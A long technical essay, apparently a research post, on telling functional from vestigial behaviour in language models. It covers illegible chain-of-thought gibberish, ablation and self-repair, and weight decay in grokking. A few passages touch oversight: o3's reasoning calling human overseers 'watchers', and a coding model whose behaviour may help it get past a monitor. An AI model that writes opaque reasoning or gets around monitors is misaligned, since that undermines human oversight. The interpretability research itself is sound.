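The results for QwQ may still hold, since nostalgebraist re-ran only DeepSeek-R1. QwQ did much worse when Jose cut its reasoning short, and in his comparison of 100 responses, the more readable ones were not much more or less accurate. Jose still thinks both results are interesting, and he suspects that the Qwen models, including QwQ, are less sensitive to the host, though he isn't confident. Neither result shows that the nonsense itself contributed to QwQ's answers. Jose's finding that the Claude models write readable text is unaffected, but the reported nonsense from R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained with less supervision, still needs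 to be checked with a separate re-run.

### What the grader counts as unreadable

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) describes similar problems, including the difficulty of reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and the limits of using a model to detect it. In a comment on Jose's post, Bernick added that different graders gave inconsistent scores, and that Chinese words seemed to affect the scores even where they made sense in context. Bernick considers the scores useful for a first pass but perhaps not precise enough to tell whether unreadable text contributes to the answer.

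The re-run contains some mild examples of this problem. The highest score among the new host's responses was 5, which only three received. The grader's reasons, which nostalgebraist quotes, were complex chemical notation, a convoluted process for naming a compound, and repetitive explanations. None of this is nonsense, and the model may need notation that is hard for an outsider to read in order to solve a chemistry problem. Jose had also heard that his grader inflated the scores of reasoning that was merely hard to follow, although he thought this mattered less than the hosting.

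Grading errors affect Jose's two tests differently. In the cutting test, a score that is too high puts the cut in the middle of good reasoning, so the text treated as nonsense looks useful. In the test of 100 responses, random errors push the correlation towards zero and make readability look irrelevant. If half the variation in the scores were random error, a measured correlation of 0.061 would correspond to a true one of about 0.086.

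Differences in length can also make unreadable text look useful. Bernick gave QwQ complete chains of thought that it had already written, had it answer several times from each, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on the same question. Less readable chains led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared once Bernick controlled for length.

Words in another language need a separate test, because the model may understand them. A commenter on 1a3orn's post quotes DeepSeek's report on R1, which says that adding a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. Switching languages may have helped a little. But performance could have fallen even if switching had no benefit, because the added reward trained the model for something besides correct answers.

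### Training small models to write gibberish

Researchers can study nonsense more directly by producing it through training, where they control the settings. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026) takes this approach with small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained them with GRPO on maths problems, mostly from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

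The most effective setting was a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each word more random. If P(w) is the model's usual probability for a word w, then at temperature T

$$P_T(w) \propto P(w)^{1/T}$$

Suppose there is one sensible next word and 150,000 others, each a billion times less likely. At a temperature of 1, the model picks one of the others about 0.015% of the time. At 1.3 this rises to about 2%, and at 1.5 to about 13%. The example is made up, but it shows how a modest rise in temperature can fill a response with random words.

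At a temperature of 1.5, and with a small bonus for less predictable text, some models wrote more and more gibberish while their accuracy held steady or improved. At 1.3, or without the bonus, they wrote little or none. One model had to work out how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. It subtracted, divided and correctly answered seven, with strings of computer code, Thai and Korean between the steps.

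The team concluded that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish. Every step needed for the answer was still there in plain English, and the odd words that replaced ordinary ones didn't seem to matter. This is better evidence than a hard chemistry question would give, because the arithmetic is simple enough for a reader to check that no step is missing. But the evidence comes only from reading the responses, since the team did not remove the gibberish and measure the effect.

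They say in a footnote that a more rigorous test would train the original model on responses with and without the gibberish and compare the results, because deleting it without retraining could cause a removal artefact. In the same footnote, they cite Jose's experiment as a reason for caution, but describe it as a test of DeepSeek-R1 with the unreadable parts removed. Jose used QwQ and removed everything after the first unreadable chunk.

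A model can benefit from learning to ignore gibberish even if the gibberish itself is useless. At a high temperature, random words will appear whether or not they help, and a model that loses its place after each one will get more answers wrong. Training therefore favours responses that continue the reasoning despite the interruptions. The team found that models trained at a temperature of 1.5 on a larger set of problems still answered correctly at a temperature of 1. They also still wrote some nonsense, although chance alone should have produced much less at that temperature.

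#### Gibberish that earned a reward

Some of the gibberish probably increased the reward, even though it didn't help with the maths. In the phone example, the reward included a bonus for unpredictable text, and writing random words is an easy way to get it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on the larger set wrote some gibberish without any bonus.

The connection is clearer in another experiment, where the team rewarded models for moving away from the reference model instead of penalizing them for it, as is usual. The models often solved the problem normally and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols. When the team lowered the temperature to 0.3, the models often remained readable despite the same reward, perhaps because they rarely produced anything strange enough to reinforce.

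Rewards for length can have a similar effect. The team asked one model to use about 500 words or word parts, and it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. A commenter trained a different model to forecast events and penalized it for straying far from a target length. Its text was normal with a target of 600 and a wide margin, strange with a target of 1,000 and a narrower margin, and complete gibberish with a target of 1,600. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model rewarded for length will keep writing when it has nothing useful to add.

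The team had hoped that tight length limits would produce compressed reasoning that was unreadable but useful. They found no good examples. In one experiment, the limits tightened during training and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, while the reasoning stayed mostly readable.

#### Whether gibberish can become useful later

Gibberish can also spread when the reward doesn't favour it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of random words that were unrelated to the text before them and had little apparent effect on the text after them. The report argues that these bursts were probably self-reinforcing, because some of the responses that contained them earned a reward. Meta reported something similar for a coding model, in a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually lowered that model's reward and became rarer early in training, but it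 could increase later when some successful responses happened to contain it.

Chance could have contributed. The January team, for example, compared only five responses to each question, so one lucky response full of gibberish could noticeably affect an update. But the team also saw some of the same words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", in separate runs with different random seeds. With such a large vocabulary, the same words would be unlikely to recur by chance alone, so the original model probably already had some tendency to produce them.

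The team thought models might learn to use the gibberish with longer training. A commenter on their post expected this to happen by default, because the gibberish is already there and using it occasionally should get more reward than never using it. In that case, some experiments would find that models ignore the gibberish, others that they use it but would do equally well with ordinary words, and others that they need it. These findings would look contradictory but could reflect different stages of one process in which incidental text becomes useful.

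This is plausible, but training can reinforce the use of gibberish only if it improves the score. A model that already solves nearly every problem in plain English has little to gain from it, so harder problems would be a fairer test. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout a long run and compare copies of each, trained briefly with and without the gibberish. If the commenter is right, the gap between the copies should grow over the run.

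### The odd vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 writes a different kind of strange text, which uses real English words in unusual ways. The Decoder reports that "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in its reasoning than in ordinary web text. Some of its other odd words had fairly stable meanings, such as "watchers", which often referred to human overseers, but "illusions" and "overshadow" seemed to change meaning from one passage to the next.

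In an informal test, one user asked o3 for a sudoku puzzle and scattered some of these words through the request. The visible summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention them. When the user replaced them with words such as "glitch" and "quantum", the summary did mention the new words. The user suggested that o3 treats its own odd words as padding. But another user who tried the second request got only a passing remark about giving the puzzle "a more glitchy feel". The difference could also be because a puzzle with a glitch theme is easier to imagine than one with a marinade theme.

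Repeating the comparison many times would make it more reliable, but it would still test the wrong thing, because a model may sensibly ignore stray words in a user's request and yet use the same words in its own reasoning. The summary may also omit something o3 wrote about those words.

Repetition in o3's reasoning is best considered separately from its odd vocabulary. When another user asked o3 what a string of its odd words meant, the model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row before moving on. Even people who disagree about the rest of o3's strange text tend to agree that loops like this do nothing. But an occasional "watchers" might be useful, since deleting it could remove the subject of a sentence that the model goes on to use.

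Researchers who later saw some of o3's reasoning from before its safety training reported that odd terms were already common but the repeated strings were much rarer. They think the safety training, which included fine-tuning on written reasoning, was largely responsible for the worst loops. If so, the loops did not spread by happening to accompany right answers to hard problems. OpenAI could check whether the loops help by giving the same problems to the checkpoints from before and after safety training. If accuracy stayed the same while the loops became more common, they would probably be doing nothing useful, although safety training also changes other things that could affect accuracy.

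## Removing the internal mechanism instead of the behaviour

Deleting words from a chain of thought can only test behaviours that show up in the words, and many learned behaviours don't. For example, a model that sorts strings of symbols into two classes gives a one-word answer, and the rule it uses exists only in its weights. To find out whether such a rule still helps, we have to disable the part of the network that implements it.

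### Attention heads and circuits

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each word or symbol in the input, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the network turns the resulting list into a score, or logit, for each possible next word.

An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the head gives every position up to that point a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It collects information from those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the list. Each layer also contains an MLP, a group of neurons that works on each position separately.

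*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of internal components that causally contribute to a model's behaviour. Its main example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", partly because three heads called name movers copy the name to the output.

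On this definition a "vestigial circuit" is a contradiction, since vestigial parts don't contribute, but researchers use the phrase anyway.

### What to put in a component's place

Later layers always receive numbers from a head, so a researcher who disables the head has to replace those numbers. The usual replacements are zeros, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Each can create its own removal artefact.

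*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for a network. If a head's output usually stays close to 5, setting it to 0 moves it as far from its usual value as setting it to 10 would, and the later layers may fail for that reason alone.

Zeroing can also hide a real contribution. Before it computes the logits, the network divides the final list by its overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head often makes the list smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. For a head with no later layers to influence, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in the right word's logit as

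$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

S and S′ are the sizes before and after the removal, and ΔDE is the change in what the head itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head supplied 0.4 of it, and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is +0.50 and the second is −0.42, so the logit rises by 0.08 even though the head had been raising it. Rushing and Nanda saw rises like this when they zeroed a head in a small model, Pythia-160M.

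Replacing a component's output with its average keeps the network closer to its normal state, but according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), it removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all of those inputs are English questions, a head that marks text as English will keep doing so after the replacement, and will therefore look useless. The average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 might average 5.

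Replacing a component's output with its output on another input, often called resample ablation, at least uses a value the network could produce. But that value carries information about the wrong input. The resulting loss therefore reflects both the missing information and the misleading information that replaced it, and it can depend heavily on which input the researcher picked.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They studied neurons that respond differently to true and false statements. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and let Δ be the second value minus the first. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a dose of

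$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here are the doses for a made-up neuron whose value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, when the model is reading the true one:

| Treatment | Neuron's value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 |
| Swap from the false version | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Only the midpoint between the neuron's values for the true and false statements removes the distinction without pushing the neuron towards either one. Setting this neuron to zero pushes it further towards "false" than a false statement would. The average over a whole dataset is usually near the midpoint, but when the pair's two values are close together, using the average can shift the neuron by a very large amount relative to the gap between them.

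None of these methods lets the model adapt, so they measure only the mechanism's immediate contribution. Brief retraining could help here too. A precaution that takes less compute is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by switching from zeros to averages. If a loss appears with both, it is less likely to be an artefact of either.

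### The parenthesis experiment

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses True or False. Two rules gave the right label for every training string. The equal-count rule labels a string True if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nested rule also requires each closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it pairs with.

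| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | False | False | Yes |
| `))()` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |
| `))((` | True | False | No |

The researchers trained each model for five passes over 200,000 different strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them True. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings like the last two in the table, where the rules give different answers. The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. They also differed in random seed and weight decay, which was zero for a third of them.

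Every model labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but the models disagreed widely on the unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 gave the nested rule's answer at least 90% of the time, though only three always did. Many others fell between the two rules.

Eighteen models instead labelled an unfamiliar string True if it began with an opening parenthesis and False if it began with a closing one, regardless of what followed. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay.

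This shortcut isn't good enough for the training task, but it is a good start. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, so the shortcut gets all the True strings right. The False strings in training begin with either symbol equally often, so it gets half of those right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

A model that guesses scores 50%. Early in training, it can raise its score to 75% by checking only the first symbol. Counting both kinds of parenthesis gives 100%, so this shortcut no longer helps once a model can count reliably. The shortcut also gives the wrong answer for every False string that begins with an opening parenthesis.

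#### Is the shortcut vestigial?

Li and colleagues suggest that these 18 models contain a vestigial circuit. On their account, the models learned the shortcut early and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but not on unfamiliar ones.

The effect of weight decay fits this account. Weight decay tends to remove mechanisms that a model no longer uses, and all 60 one-layer models trained with it followed the equal-count rule. The checkpoints also fit, because many one-layer models that ended up following the equal-count rule went through a phase of labelling about 55% of the unfamiliar strings False, which is the share that begin with a closing parenthesis. Where the researchers had saved the weights and could check individual answers, one-layer models in this phase almost always went by the first symbol. They needed to check individual answers because some deeper models also reached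 55% without using this shortcut.

Li and colleagues did not locate or disable the vestigial circuit, so it is still a hypothesis. The phases they chart also come from models that had already reached 99% on familiar strings. To show that the shortcut was once useful, we would need earlier checkpoints that scored about 75% on familiar strings and made their mistakes on False strings that began with an opening parenthesis.

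A single rule could also explain the results without any suppression. Suppose a model answers True only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule makes no mistakes in training, because no training string with equal counts begins with a closing parenthesis. All the unfamiliar strings have equal counts, so the first symbol decides every answer. The first-symbol check might still be functional, because it could help on familiar strings. A one-layer model could have trouble telling 19 closing parentheses from 21, and a closing parenthesis at the start would show that the answer is False.

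To decide between these explanations, we could find the components that respond to the first symbol and disable them at several checkpoints. If the shortcut is vestigial, disabling these components should lower accuracy on familiar strings at an early checkpoint but not in the finished model.

The shortcut is a serious problem for anyone who tests a mechanism only on familiar inputs. On familiar strings, the 18 models are about as accurate as models that simply count. If disabling the shortcut made no difference on those strings, a researcher might conclude that it did nothing. But if the model then used the equal-count rule instead, its answers would change on about 55% of the unfamiliar strings.

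### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to predict how a model would treat unfamiliar strings by observing its attention heads on familiar ones. They looked for heads that track nesting. In `())(`, the number of opening parentheses minus the number of closing ones, counted from left to right, goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The count falls below zero at the third symbol, and one such violation is enough to break the nested rule.

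In some models, a head's attention at the end of the string clearly separated violations from the other symbols. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% gave the nested rule's answer on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the models that answered this way had no such head, so its absence was a weaker predictor than its presence.

We might expect these heads to carry out the nested rule. To test this, the researchers made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which destroys any pattern in the attention. The result depended on which pattern a model's heads had shown on the unfamiliar strings:

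- Some heads always attended to violations. Models with these heads followed the nested rule less after the ablation, so the heads seem to have supported it.
- Other heads attended to violations only if the string's final total was below zero, and otherwise to the remaining symbols. Models with these heads followed the nested rule more after the ablation, so the heads seem to have been suppressing the rule they predicted.

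The same pattern appeared when the researchers disabled one head at a time, and when they used average attention instead of even attention. But when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to make models with either kind of head follow the nested rule less. This may be partly because a quarter of the second kind switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar strings. A head's role can therefore change with the input, so a label based on familiar inputs may be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

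Li and colleagues don't think the suppressing heads are vestigial, because these heads were more common in models trained with weight decay. They suggest the heads could be by-products of learning the nested rule, like Gould and Lewontin's spandrels, or working mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to unfamiliar strings considerably. The correlation between the two effects across models was just 0.24. An ablation's harmlessness on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence of how it would affect other inputs.

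The researchers also studied 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. The training sentences were consistent with moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to move it correctly, but disabling these heads had almost no effect on familiar or unfamiliar sentences. The heads may be by-products with no use, or they may do useful work that other parts of the model can take over.

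### How a needed part can look useless

Suppose two components, A and B, each detect the right answer, and a later layer adds 6 to that answer's logit if at least one of them detects it. Removing only one component doesn't change the logit, just as removing one check has no effect when a model checks a result twice. Removing both lowers the logit by 6, and the model has to guess.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate and distinguishes it from two others. In an AND gate, the later layer needs both components. In an ADDER gate, it adds their contributions together. If the total support is 6 logits each time, the losses are:

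| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of separate losses | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| ADDER | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| AND | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Testing components one at a time gives the right total only for the ADDER. Retraining doesn't solve the problem with the OR gate, because B makes up for the loss of A immediately, so A's adapted contribution is also zero. This correctly shows that we can remove A from this model, but it would be a mistake to test B in the same way and then remove both.

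*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier studies of head pruning, which removes attention heads to make a model smaller. It reports that these studies consistently found a few critical heads and many dispensable ones. In one procedure it describes, researchers remove the heads with the smallest effects and retest the remaining heads after each removal, in case one of them has become more important.

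#### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how each ablation changed what each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer.

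A later attention layer often began to contribute more. The researchers named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was no longer promoting that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

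It isn't obvious why a model can repair damage that it never suffers in use. Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. But this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component by accident. If so, having backups would help during training, but self-repair would be vestigial in the finished model.

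In later work, Rushing and Nanda disabled individual heads on a million words and word parts of ordinary text. They found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to the next, sometimes more than making up for the loss. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalisation, which involves no backup. In the GPT-2 name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the repair to two heads that normally hold back the name the model is about to predict, and that have less to hold back without the name movers.

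#### Backups and brakes

Ahmad and colleagues argue that this last kind of compensation is the general rule. They think a component that seems to step in after an ablation was already acting as a brake, and the ablation merely releases it. They tested this on a true-or-false task in four models by changing the dose to one or two important neurons in small steps. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components tested changed roughly linearly with the dose, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after a serious loss would stay flat and then jump. Of those 68, 52 moved in the direction that opposes the change. The evidence covers only this task and a check on GPT-2's name task, where seven of ten heads fitted the pattern.

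A brake affects our conclusions differently from a backup. Suppose A adds 3 logits and a brake, B, subtracts half of whatever A adds, so the net benefit is 1.5. Removing A reduces the total by 1.5 logits, which is less than A's direct contribution but is the model's actual loss. Removing B as well changes nothing further. If B were a backup, removing both would reduce the total by more than removing A alone.

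Many models also seem to counteract parts of their own computation in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, even without ablation. In one model, OLMo 7B, this tendency was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When researchers ablate a layer in such a model, the next layer no longer has that layer's output to reverse, so some of the apparent repair is the absence of its usual correction.

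A model can also compensate for components that are damaged rather than removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) stored the weights of ten heads in a small model, Pythia-410M, at very low precision, which damaged the heads without disabling them. Their direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's output fell by only 0.54.

#### Testing components together

A component can look useless if the researcher only counts changed answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images when the image conflicts with what they learned in training. In one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed all 21 heads, 85.5% stayed the same whichever single head they removed. But removing a single head still reduced the model's preference for the answer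 from training by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads are therefore more like an ADDER, where contributions sum, than an OR gate, where any one input is enough, and measuring logits reveals contributions that counting changed answers misses. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the answers changed by removing the whole group stayed the same under every single-head removal, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

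Measuring logits isn't enough to detect a backup that is completely inactive until something else fails. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. Neither has any effect there, so removing either changes nothing.

GPT-2's name task comes close to this. Removing the three name movers only reduced the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. This doesn't by itself rule out Ahmad's explanation, because a brake can also make the joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses. In the example above, removing A loses 1.5 logits and removing the brake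 gains 1.5. These separate effects add up to zero, but removing both loses 1.5 logits.

Testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and newer models have many more heads. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting with a group that is known to matter. They remove each other head both with and without the group in place, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect when the group is missing. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method was much less informative on a wider range of tasks, where its rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

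The starting group is harder to choose for a component we suspect is vestigial, because we first have to guess which other parts might be doing its job. We could disable the most likely ones and check whether removing the component then makes things worse. If it does, the component is a working backup, but if it doesn't, we may have disabled the wrong parts.

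## Testing whether training still maintains the behaviour

We can continue training the model with a changed reward and see what happens to the behaviour. Unlike disabling parts of a finished model, this doesn't require us to guess which other parts of the network could do the same job, because further training will bring any substitutes into use.

For example, the coding model's long attempts at a fix may help it get past the monitor. To find out, we could keep training two copies of the model for the same number of updates, one with the monitor and one without. If the long attempts become rarer only in the copy without the monitor, the monitor was helping to maintain the behaviour. We could also keep the monitor and subtract a small amount from the reward whenever a response contains a long attempt. Or we could train the model to stop making them, restore the original reward, and see whether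 they come back.

| Change to the training | Functional behaviour | Vestigial behaviour | Incidental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the suspected benefit | Loses its support and may fade | Does the same as in an unchanged copy | Does the same as in an unchanged copy |
| Add a small cost | Stays if its benefit exceeds the cost | Fades | Fades |
| Remove the behaviour, then restore the original training | Returns | Stays away | Usually stays away, but may return if it shares weights with something training still rewards |

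We can also use the penalty to estimate how much the behaviour adds to the reward. If the behaviour raises the average reward by G and we subtract a penalty c for it, training reinforces it only when G is greater than c. If it survives a penalty of 0.01 but fades under 0.03, G is probably between the two, provided that both runs were long enough and the model didn't find a way to get the same benefit with a smaller penalty.

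Withdrawing the benefit is a weaker test, because a behaviour that was functional until yesterday may simply persist as a vestigial one.

The return test can also mislead. Fine-tuning may hide a behaviour without erasing the weights that produce it, so the behaviour could return quickly even if it isn't useful. We can check for this by training another copy with a reward that the behaviour can't affect. If the behaviour returns there too, its return under the original reward isn't evidence that it helps.

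### How unused traits fade in biology

Biologists call it "relaxed selection" when a trait loses the benefit that used to maintain it. For example, many populations of Mexican cavefish, which live in dark caves, have lost the eyes that their relatives in surface rivers still have.

Mutations that damage an unused trait no longer harm the animal, so they can accumulate. If the trait also takes a lot of energy, as eyes do, selection will favour animals that have less of it. Selection can be much faster than accumulation alone. Suppose one in a million copies of a gene gets a disabling mutation each generation. If the gene is useless but harmless, the simplest model gives an average wait of about a million generations before such a mutation takes over the population. If losing the gene gives an animal a 1% advantage, a disabling mutation takes about 1,400 generations to spread from 0.1% of the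 population to 99.9%.

An unused trait may survive because it takes few resources to maintain, because few mutations affect it, or because it only recently stopped being useful. Griffiths allows for this by requiring a waiting period before a trait counts as a vestige.

Networks don't have mutations, but random variation between updates can have a similar effect. A behaviour that lowers reward also declines much as a harmful trait does in biology, except when nearly every response contains the behaviour. Under natural selection, reducing a trait to 50% takes about 1.5 times as long from 99.9% as from 99%. In reinforcement learning, it takes about nine times as long, because the expected update against the behaviour shrinks as responses without it become rarer.

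Suppose the algorithm compares responses in groups of eight. If the behaviour appears in 99.9% of responses, all eight will contain it in 99.2% of groups, and in those groups the algorithm will have no response without the behaviour to compare them with. We could instruct the model to leave the behaviour out of some responses, but the update would have to account for the changed sampling.

### How long unused weights should last

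Weight decay works against unused weights even when every response contains the behaviour. In the decoupled form, which the common algorithm AdamW uses, each training step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If nothing else affects the weight, its size after t steps is

$$w_t = w_0(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx w_0e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

and its half-life is

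$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}$$

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Half-life in steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 69,315 | 90.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 6.9 million | 99.9% |

We should compare the half-life with the length of the run before treating survival as evidence of use. With the settings in the middle row, an unused weight would keep about nine-tenths of its size after 10,000 steps, so a weight's survival would be almost no evidence that it is used. The learning rate in the last row is more typical of reinforcement learning on language models, and at that rate weight decay will hardly affect an unused behaviour before training ends. With the settings in the top row, something would almost certainly be maintaining a weight that was still large after 10,000 steps.

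If the learning rate changes during training, the formula should use the sum of the learning rates over all steps instead of the learning rate times t. A mechanism's output can also fade faster than its weights. For example, if the weights in each of three layers halve, a signal passing through all three shrinks to an eighth of its size, though normalisation can cancel some of this shrinkage. The formula doesn't apply to the older form of weight decay, which adds the penalty to the gradient before an algorithm such as Adam rescales it.

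We can use the half-life to judge when a weight's survival needs an explanation, but the explanation may be a different task that uses the same weight rather than the behaviour we are studying.

### Modular addition and the clean-up phase

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a useful mechanism as it replaced an earlier one. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

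The model soon got every training pair right but nearly all the unseen pairs wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then the model was treating numbers as positions around a circle and adding them by rotation. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computed approximately

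$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when c is the correct remainder. The model used five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies, and α_k is the strength of each. Removing any one key frequency from the final model made its predictions much worse, while removing all the non-key frequencies slightly improved them.

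This gave Nanda and colleagues a way to track both mechanisms at earlier checkpoints. They removed the key frequencies to see how well the model did without the general method, then kept only those frequencies to see how well the method worked alone. Training fell into three phases:

| Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The model memorised the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method formed, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low |
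| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply |

The model used the settings in the top row of the half-life table, and each epoch was one training step. The middle phase therefore lasted about 11.5 half-lives, enough for weight decay alone to shrink an unsupported weight to 0.03% of its initial size. At the end of that phase, the memorised solution was still strong enough to spoil the answers to unseen pairs, so training was probably still maintaining much of it. The clean-up phase lasted another 6.6 half-lives, enough to shrink an unsupported weight to about 1% of its size at the start of the clean-up.

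The memorised solution was functional at first, because the model needed it to get the training pairs right. Once the general method could do this alone, what remained of the memorised solution was vestigial for that purpose and harmful on unseen pairs. The researchers' models did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. We can't rely on weight decay to have removed the first-symbol shortcut in the parenthesis models, because the shortcut appeared only in models trained without it.

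#### Why one mechanism replaces another

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general method wins because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. They write the total loss as

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose memorising needs weights of size 40 and the general method needs weights of size 20 for the same predictions. The penalties are then 800α and 200α, so training can lower the total loss by switching to the general method even though the model already gets every training pair right.

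Memorising requires larger weights with each extra example, but a general method doesn't. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would require smaller weights than the general method below some critical amount of data. They tested this by training models on all the examples until they had learned the general method, then continuing on a small subset. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the omitted examples fell from 100% to nearly zero. As they had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay hardly affected the final accuracy.

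In this continued-training test, a mechanism fades even though it still works. The model's general method for addition still gave the right answer to every example in the smaller training set, but a more efficient substitute had become available. The general method was no longer functional for those examples, on the definition used here, because the model could do equally well without it. Anyone who wanted the model to add other numbers still needed the general method.

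A model can also keep two mechanisms when neither is clearly more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 models on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, apparently because they used a mixture of both mechanisms. So a mechanism can persist through a long training run even if another could replace it.

Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, but other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour smaller weights. A network can also lose a general solution in other ways. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits for up to ten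 million steps. Its accuracy on new digits improved at around a million steps and later fell substantially, while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Weight decay reduced the fall but didn't prevent it.

#### When the training method preserves unused weight

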